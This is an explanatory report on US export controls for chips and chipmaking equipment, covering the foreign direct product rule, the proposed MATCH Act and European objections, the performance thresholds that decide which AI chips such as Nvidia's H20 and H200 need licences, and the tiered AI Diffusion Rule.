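The older national security version of the rule is fairly narrow. It covers foreign products only if they are on the US control list for national security reasons, are made with particular US technology, and are going to countries such as China and Russia, so it would not cover an ordinary phone processor.

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the company could still have its own chips made in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so BIS widened the rule again that August. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* notes that the Huawei rule was new because it targeted a specific entity.

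On 3 February 2022 BIS moved its scattered FDPR provisions into one section of the regulations (Federal Register, 2022). Three weeks later, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced two more versions of the rule for Russia and Belarus. That October it adapted the Huawei model for Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing and added a version for advanced chips.

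| Version | Foreign-made products covered | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items on the US list for national security reasons | China, Russia and other countries of concern |
| Huawei, 2020 | Any item made with specified US technology | Huawei and other companies with the same footnote |
| Russia and Belarus, February 2022 | Items on the US control list made with specified US technology | Russia and Belarus |
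| Named Chinese organisations, October 2022 | Any item made with specified US technology | Organisations on the Entity List with a separate footnote |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | High-performance chips and computers that contain them | China at first, later more countries |
| Chipmaking equipment, December 2024 | Specified machines, including those that contain a chip made with US technology | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |

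The December 2024 version covers machines because of the chips inside them. A deposition machine, which lays thin films of material on a wafer, needs ordinary chips to run. If those chips were made with American tools, the whole machine can come under US jurisdiction, even if a South Korean company built it. BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for listed machines that contain a controlled American chip. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses American tools, so the rule could reach nearly all toolmakers worldwide.

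### Exemptions for countries with similar controls

When BIS introduced the Russia rules in February 2022, it exempted exports from partner countries that had committed to similar controls, including the EU members, Britain and Japan. South Korea was not on the first list, so its companies might have had to ask BIS for permission to sell their own products to Russia. South Korea agreed to adopt matching controls and joined the list in early March.

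The lithography rules show the same bargain on a smaller scale. In October 2023 BIS removed the de minimis threshold for certain older lithography machines, which use light to print chip patterns onto wafers, when they were going to factories that make advanced chips. The change exempted machines that the exporting country had on its own control list. Japan had listed them in July 2023, so its exports were not affected. The Netherlands had not, so any controlled American part could bring a Dutch machine under US rules. According to BIS, the Dutch government added the machines to its list on 9 September 2024, which qualified them for the exemption too.

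Once the US Bureau of Industry and Security claims jurisdiction over an item, the companies that sell it need an American licence whether or not their own government controls it. That government can regain the licensing decision by adding the item to its own control list. Governments that match American controls get easier access to American products through the licence exception of September 2024, and less American interference through the exemption from the foreign direct product rule.

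Like the licence exception, the lithography exemption does not depend on how the exporting country decides on licences. Supporters of tougher controls want the United States to consider those decisions as well.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan matter because American companies do not make every kind of chipmaking machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In Japan, Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, and Tokyo Electron makes deposition and etching tools.

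After the United States imposed controls in October 2022, China's advanced chip factories could still buy much of what they needed from other countries, and American toolmakers stood to lose business to foreign competitors. American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. They didn't publish its terms, so outsiders have had to infer them from what each government did next.

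Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and the first Dutch ones that September. The Dutch government had criticised the American restrictions but still introduced its own and has tightened them several times since, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Both countries' controls apply to all regions and do not name China, an approach closer to how the export control regimes work.

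China can still buy some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The better ones, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. A factory can use them to expose the same wafer several times and make more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow.

Servicing is the bigger gap. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine. The two companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. A factory that stocked up on machines before the controls began can therefore keep them running with the manufacturers' help.

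### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, would require the US government to close these gaps if allies do not. Representative Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) set out a detailed version for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill.

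Under the April text, US officials would have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This resembles Wassenaar's criterion of foreign availability. The list would have to include certain items from the start, among them the current US entry on older lithography machines, broadened by removing some of its technical limits.

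American diplomats would meanwhile ask the allied suppliers to adopt two sets of controls. One is a presumption of denial for sales of chokepoint equipment to anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. The other covers a much wider range of items going to China's toolmakers and advanced chip factories. Allies would also have to require licences for servicing, which the text defines to include remote software updates, training and troubleshooting.

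After 240 days, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had complied or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to exports from the named countries. It could do this by restricting how foreign companies use essential American components or by claiming jurisdiction over the machines. Any controlled American content in a machine would be enough to claim jurisdiction, as would a foreign chip presumed to depend on American technology.

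An ally that later matched the American controls could get an exemption. If it then weakened them, including through its licensing decisions, the United States would have 60 days to reimpose its own controls. This would fix a weakness in the existing exemptions, which do not depend on how a country decides on licences. It would also give the United States something like the veto that CoCom members once had over each other's sales, but the allies would get no such veto.

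The bill has changed since April. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that allies would have 150 days to align. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provisions, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. That may make little practical difference, because under the April text, officials are expected to review servicing applications with the same presumption of denial as sales.

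### The defence bill and the European response

In July, supporters of the MATCH Act moved to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns AI chip sales. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes his approval as the last one the measures needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence package. The MATCH Act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the full package. A final vote was due before the end-of-year recess.

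The Dutch government spent the preceding weeks trying to get the bill removed. On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026). He said attaching the bill to defence legislation had made it much more likely to pass soon. The next day, ten members of parliament proposed that the government urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

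Other European governments supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Germany has an industrial stake because two of its companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, are key suppliers to ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

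Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined the meeting by video. A senior European official cited in a Taiwanese news report said the White House has described the bill to the Europeans as an initiative of Congress (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

### The case for compelling allies

Supporters can point out that several years of negotiation have not closed the servicing gap. The United States imposed its controls first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Many in Congress think they have had long enough. A firm deadline would also stop Chinese factories from stockpiling machines and parts during further talks.

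Fairness is also part of the case. American toolmakers gave up servicing revenue in China because their government told them to, while their foreign competitors kept theirs. ChinaTalk reports that servicing there can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income. If the controls protect all the allies, it is hard to defend making American companies bear most of the cost. Their sacrifice also achieves less if foreign companies keep the factories in China running.

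The effect on China could be large. A ChinaTalk article cites experts who think that unserviced machines would all stop working within a year, but calls this too optimistic. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, and Chinese factories could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace, although Chinese companies may be able to supply some of them, including light sources. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not, so the bill would probably do the most damage there.

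Putting the controls in law would also stop a president from trading them away in talks with China, which would make the American commitment more credible to allies. The April text expires after five years, however, so ChinaTalk's description of the controls as almost immutable seems too strong.

### Sovereignty, retaliation and American parts

The Dutch government already controls ASML's exports and has repeatedly tightened the rules. Its main objection is to another country deciding what Dutch companies may sell from Dutch territory. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico this was unacceptable between partners. An ally that has a control forced on it has less reason to share intelligence or investigate its own companies than an ally that agreed to the control, and BIS would struggle to police equipment makers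 abroad without that help.

Šefčovič says that Europe's controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". He and the American critics are talking about different things. Servicing an old machine in China is legal under the Dutch rules, so it isn't a leak in his sense, but Congress wants to stop it.

European companies would also bear much of the cost. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, and JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. China could also retaliate, for example by restricting rare earths. Its July restrictions on 14 European entities show that it is willing to punish European companies for government policies it dislikes.

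ASML argues that the bill would backfire by speeding up the development of China's own equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already close. It is weaker for lithography, because China has strong reasons to replace ASML's machines whatever Congress does, and it still can't make comparable ones in volume.

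A longer-term risk is that foreign toolmakers will stop buying American parts. A company whose machine contains 30 per cent controlled American content can escape the ordinary de minimis rule by cutting the share to 25 per cent. The MATCH Act would remove this option. Under the April text, even a machine with no American parts could come under US control if its chips depended on American technology. The rule would be hard to evade in the next few years, because a toolmaker would have to find chips from a factory free of American technology. But it would also give foreign companies a reason to avoid American suppliers when they design their next machines, and governments a reason to pay for alternatives. Each supplier they replaced would reduce the use of American technology on which the FDPR's jurisdiction depends.

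### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to impose its controls on European companies before. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. ChinaTalk notes that he did so with little consultation.

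European governments shared some of Reagan's anger about Poland but rejected his claim to jurisdiction, and they ordered their companies to continue the work. In September a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, five months after extending them.

ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such a revolt. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on for years, so an American rule would not surprise them. Both countries have also implicitly accepted the FDPR as a way to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through other countries. Western European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas sales of chipmaking equipment to China mainly benefit particular companies.

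The last point understates how much the Dutch government believes is at stake, since ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company and Sjoerdsma treats the matter as one of national interest. Like the 1982 ban, the bill would also interfere with business that allies had already approved, because it covers servicing machines that ASML sold legally.

But the Netherlands would find it harder to defy the United States this time. ASML gets light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, and the American government could stop those exports if the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep servicing machines in China. So far Sjoerdsma has not threatened to give such an order. He has said only that the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it becomes law.

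Reagan could end the pipeline dispute by withdrawing his own order, but a president could not repeal the MATCH Act, so the easiest way to back down would be to enforce it weakly. ChinaTalk expects that the administration would probably do no more than the law requires.

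## How a chip is defined as a controlled item

The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies only above a certain level of performance, so BIS had to define that level in a way that a factory in Taiwan could check. The definition is in Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, an entry on the US dual-use control list. The entry sets thresholds for total processing performance and performance density, which anyone can calculate from a chip's specifications, and doesn't name any products.

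### Two measures of a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) counts each of these steps as two operations, as chipmakers do, and defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

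The speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, added up over all its processing units. Bit length matters because most AI chips can trade precision for speed. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers may perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both work out to a TPP of 4,800. If the TPP differs between formats, the highest counts, so a company can't lower a chip's score by quoting a different number format.

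Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only logic silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding older silicon. BIS added this measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by combining smaller ones.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
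| a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and part b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send part b chips to China without an individual licence if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are exempt from the entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

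### Why the H100 is over the limit and the H20 is not

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is far above these limits. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not count this shortcut, and without it the speed is 989.4 trillion, according to Lockwood's notes. Data sheets already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the calculation is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. The 8-bit figure gives the same result.

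The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Both figures give a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the level at which part b begins. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its performance density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The second test in part b starts at a density of 3.2, so the H20 narrowly avoids that one too.

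Nvidia got these numbers by taking the large H100 chip and disabling much of it. Only 78 of its 144 processor blocks appear to be active, 41 per cent fewer than in the best H100. The TPP is 85 per cent lower, so Nvidia must also have slowed the AI arithmetic in the remaining blocks. The unused silicon still counts towards the area, which keeps the density down.

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" and reported that Nvidia already had samples. Designing a chip to fall just within a limit is legal, and any fixed limit encourages it, because designers can use the same published threshold that exporters rely on to work out exactly how much performance they have to remove.

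### How the line moved between 2022 and 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first attempt, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for China only if a chip reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia avoided the requirement by making the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links.

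In 2023 BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It dropped link speed from the definition and added performance density. It also fixed an ambiguity in the calculation that companies had complained about. Under the 2022 rule, the bit length was that of the longest input or output, so a 16-bit multiplication with a 32-bit result counted as 32 bits. The bit length now depends only on the numbers being multiplied.

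Unlike Wassenaar's members, BIS did not need anyone else's consent. It rejected requests for longer notice because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. Even so, Nvidia had samples of the H20 soon after the new rule came out.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. It did so through an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

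Neither the H20's specifications nor the thresholds in 3A090 changed during those four months. An ally that had copied the American entry word for word would still not have controlled the H20, because the letter was not part of the entry. The fee also made it harder to present the control as a judgement about security.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that applications to export the H200 to China would be refused. It left the limits in 3A090 unchanged, so the chip still needs a licence, but it added higher limits that determine how officials review the application. They review it case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is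 below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Otherwise, they presume refusal.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Position under the published rules for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Just below the limits in 3A090 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | Licence needed, possible case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Licence needed, possible case-by-case review |
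| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Licence needed, possible case-by-case review |

According to figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, AMD's MI325X is only 1 per cent below the new TPP limit. The rule mentions the chip by name alongside the H200. BIS therefore seems to have based the limit on products that companies were already selling, not on a level of computing power that it considered dangerous.

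The rule makes it harder to repeat the H20 strategy. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), it covers only chips that were on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, so a new chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with a TPP of 20,999 wouldn't qualify for the easier treatment. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the country.

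Other conditions restrict quantity, which a limit on a single chip does not. A company may ship to China no more than half the quantity of a product that it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could ship up to 500,000 to China.

The exporter must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, doubts that Chinese orders can be kept from affecting American supply, because the H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's newer B200. If the supply of that memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that the lost B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s sold, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 for each B200. Memory makers can expand production, but it is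 reasonable to assume fixed supply over a few months.

Oddly, the rule allows case-by-case review if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes denial if the company wants them for one in Malaysia. The rule also excludes re-exports, so the chips have to ship from the United States.

The looser policy has not produced lasting trade. By early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Faisal reports, and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

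### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon take part of this decision away from BIS. Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Like the MATCH Act, it was due to go into the final package but was not yet law on 4 December 2026.

As Faisal describes it, the act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-generation chips, including the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. The act also addresses Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

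The B200 is already well above the January limit of 21,000, so BIS reviews license applications to export it to China with a presumption of denial. The ban would therefore change little at first. It would mainly stop the administration from relaxing the policy on Blackwell chips by issuing a new rule, as it did for the H200. The 18-month term would at least force Congress to revisit the question.

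### Thirty years of speed limits for computers

Governments have tried to control computing power by speed before. The United States used the measure that Wassenaar inherited from CoCom, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to set its own limits for different groups of countries. Those limits rose quickly for countries including China and Russia.

| Year | US limit for countries such as China and Russia |
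|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new measure |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

Officials raised the limit for military buyers 95-fold in six years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple used the export restrictions to advertise the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a kind of supercomputer.

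Wassenaar members agreed to abandon MTOPS in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the replacement into American law. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. It gives more weight to vector processors, which were typical of supercomputers, than to ordinary ones. This more accurately described the machines that governments worried about, but computers kept getting faster, and by 2023 the limit had risen another 93-fold.

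Whether this counts as failure depends on the control's purpose. A government that wants to keep a rival a few years behind has to raise its limit as the technology improves. The H200 rule does roughly that by allowing China to buy a chip from the previous generation. But if the government thinks a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in itself, each increase allows sales it meant to prevent. American officials have used both arguments for AI chips, but a single threshold cannot serve both purposes as chips improve.

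BIS can keep the same performance limit on AI chips for longer than it could on the computers of the 1990s without catching ordinary buyers, because very few companies make the chips and consumers do not need data-centre chips at home. But large numbers of gaming cards will eventually reach a TPP of 4,800, where their exemption ends.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has tried setting threshold increases in advance. A note it added to 3A090 helps factories, which may not know how fast a customer's design will run. They must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless, for example, an approved company designed it or a reliable packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A shared control list could also schedule increases, since members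 would then have to reach consensus only once for several years of changes.

### Many weaker chips, faster memory and cheaper training

Developers train frontier models on many chips at once. By TPP, about seven H20s equal one H100, and the H20's fast links, at 900 gigabytes a second, let a buyer connect large numbers of them. Such a cluster would need more electricity and space than one built from H100s and would lose some performance in communication between chips, but a determined government could cover the extra expense.

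The performance density limit only partly stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit, but the density would still be 19.4 and all four would need licences. If the designer cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside the entry entirely. Ansari points out that the controls give governments no way to detect buyers who pool weaker chips. The United States has therefore also limited the total computing power going to a country or data centre.

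Memory is the more serious omission, because TPP measures only arithmetic. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new piece of text, and its arithmetic units often sit idle during the reads. The H20 reads memory about 19 per cent faster than the standard H100, and SemiAnalysis calculated that it would run language models more than 20 per cent faster, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H100 is much better for training, where arithmetic matters more.

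In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. China's own AI chips depend on imported HBM, so the control was meant to slow their production. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) set the limit at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. It again chose a density, because a chipmaker could otherwise have used a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost.

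The same rule corrected an older definition of advanced memory chips. BIS had relied on the spacing of their circuits, but manufacturers could redesign or stack the memory cells to fit in more memory without reducing that spacing. BIS switched to the area of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

The HBM control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could no longer freely import HBM stacks to put in its own chips, but until the letter of April 2025 it could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM. The January 2026 rule was better designed in this respect because it limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

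More efficient training methods are harder to account for in a control list. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, every chip below the limit becomes twice as useful for that purpose, though its specifications stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made to fit the 2022 rule. Ansari also lists training spread across many sites as a threat to controls based on computing power. BIS could lower the thresholds in response, but it would then catch more chips with ordinary uses and have to lower them again after the next improvement.

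### AI chips on the shared lists

None of the four regimes' lists has an entry for AI chips based on total processing performance (TPP). The matching national controls of 2024 do not include one either. The closest to a shared entry is the EU common list's entry for advanced computing circuits, which may not cover every chip used for AI.

Wassenaar's older entry on computers covers some AI hardware by accident. An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or about 60 weighted teraflops after the adjustment for vector processors. On a plain reading, a server with two linked H100s exceeds the entry's limit of 70 weighted teraflops. The H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a buyer could link more than 70 of them and stay below the limit. Because Nvidia can reduce a chip's 64-bit speed with little harm to its value for AI, this entry is a poor substitute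 for one written for AI.

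## Grading by sensitivity and by country, from missiles to AI chips

A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence, but licensing officers must still decide which applications to approve. They can be stricter about the most dangerous items, whoever is buying, or about certain countries, whatever the item. The Missile Technology Control Regime takes the first approach. The United States tried the second in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted nearly every country into three tiers. BIS never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but its replacement still treats some countries as riskier than others and also restricts customers based on where their parent company is headquartered.

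### The missile regime's two categories

Category I of the missile regime's list covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to Brockmann, members should apply an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" to these exports and approve them only rarely. Category II covers missiles and drones that can fly as far with a smaller payload, along with a wide range of parts, materials and technology. Members decide on these case by case, but the presumption of denial applies if the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

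The founders chose the numbers with nuclear weapons in mind. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple early warhead, and 300 kilometres was far enough to matter in a regional war. A manufacturer can't escape Category I by quoting a missile's range with a heavy load, because members also consider how far it would fly with a lighter one. A missile that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres may well carry 500 kilograms for more than 300.

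With a line like this, a company that designs a rocket able to carry a tonne for 1,000 kilometres knows before it meets a customer that it will almost certainly not get an export licence. The guidelines also don't rank countries, at least on paper, so a refused buyer has less reason to take offence.

### How drones outgrew the 1987 line

In 1987 an uncrewed aircraft that could carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres was in effect a cruise missile, but by the 2010s it could also be a slow, propeller-driven surveillance aircraft that returned to base. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms and has a range of about 1,850 kilometres, so it fell into Category I alongside ballistic missiles. China, which is outside the regime, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, so the United States was losing sales without keeping such drones out of the Middle East.

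American officials spent about two years trying to persuade the other members to relax the treatment of slower drones, but could not get consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat certain large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to Category II. The Reaper flies at less than 500, so officials could now consider sales of it case by case. Cruise missiles and fast jet-powered drones stayed under the stricter policy.

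In January 2025 President Biden allowed case-by-case review of some Category I exports, including missiles, to partners with strong export controls. That September the Trump administration said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The change made it easier to sell Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia.

The 2020 change was defensible on technical grounds. A slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear warhead, and speed is a sensible way to separate surveillance aircraft from cruise missiles. The January 2025 change, by contrast, made the treatment of a missile depend on who was buying it, which introduced country tiers into a regime that had graded only items.

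The published limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres stayed the same throughout, because changing them required Russia's consent. But Russia is just as free to reinterpret them, and the United States would have trouble objecting after reinterpreting them three times in just over five years.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, companies needed an American licence to export the most powerful AI chips only if the chips were going to certain countries or customers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world but relaxed it according to each country's tier. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aims as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors and supplying countries and companies that accept security conditions.

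| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 allies | No individual licence for companies headquartered in the group, on certain conditions |
| Middle | More than 100 other countries | Licence usually granted until the country reached its cap |
| Restricted | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

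The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. None of the four regimes has admitted Taiwan, but a single government writing its own list can include whichever suppliers matter.

Hogan Lovells explains that, for certain transactions, even favoured buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the group, and that renting them out over the internet counted as a transfer. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chips left.

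The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the cap allowed about 49,900 of them, and people usually described it as 50,000 H100s. The American company xAI already had twice that many chips in a single data centre in Memphis. Because the cap counted computing power, fewer than 22,000 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, would have filled it.

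Small orders did not count towards the cap. A university or company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence, enough for most research but far too few to train a frontier model.

Approved data-centre operators could also install chips that did not count towards the cap. A company headquartered in the favoured group could get a single approval for the whole middle tier if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

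A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for approval one country at a time, and its allowance in each would have grown to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. That is more than six times the country cap of 50,000, so the cap was less severe than it appears. Its main effect would have been to push large projects towards operators that accepted American security and reporting rules.

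### Objections from the middle tier

Ten of the favoured allies were EU members, but the other 17 members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were left out. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. It argued that it was in the United States' interest to sell chips to the whole EU without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

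The split would have caused practical problems within the EU's single market. A German company could have installed 60,000 H100s in Munich without an individual licence. The same project by a Polish company in Warsaw would have exceeded Poland's entire cap unless the company was approved as an operator. Shipping chips from one city to the other would also have counted as a re-export under American law.

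It was also unclear how a country could join the favoured group. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the favoured tier, but Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was not. Washington had reason to trust Ireland with data centres, since American technology companies run many there, but it published no criteria that Poland could try to meet. Middle-tier governments could double their cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, but they would have stayed in the same tier.

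American companies opposed the rule too. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and Microsoft argued that customers in the middle tier would doubt that they could rely on American supply and turn to China. Both companies had commercial reasons to object, but the concern about reliability applied even if China's chips were worse than Nvidia's, because a government planning a data centre for the next ten years has to consider what it will be able to buy later.

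### Why BIS dropped the rule in May 2025

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, partners and allies had protested.

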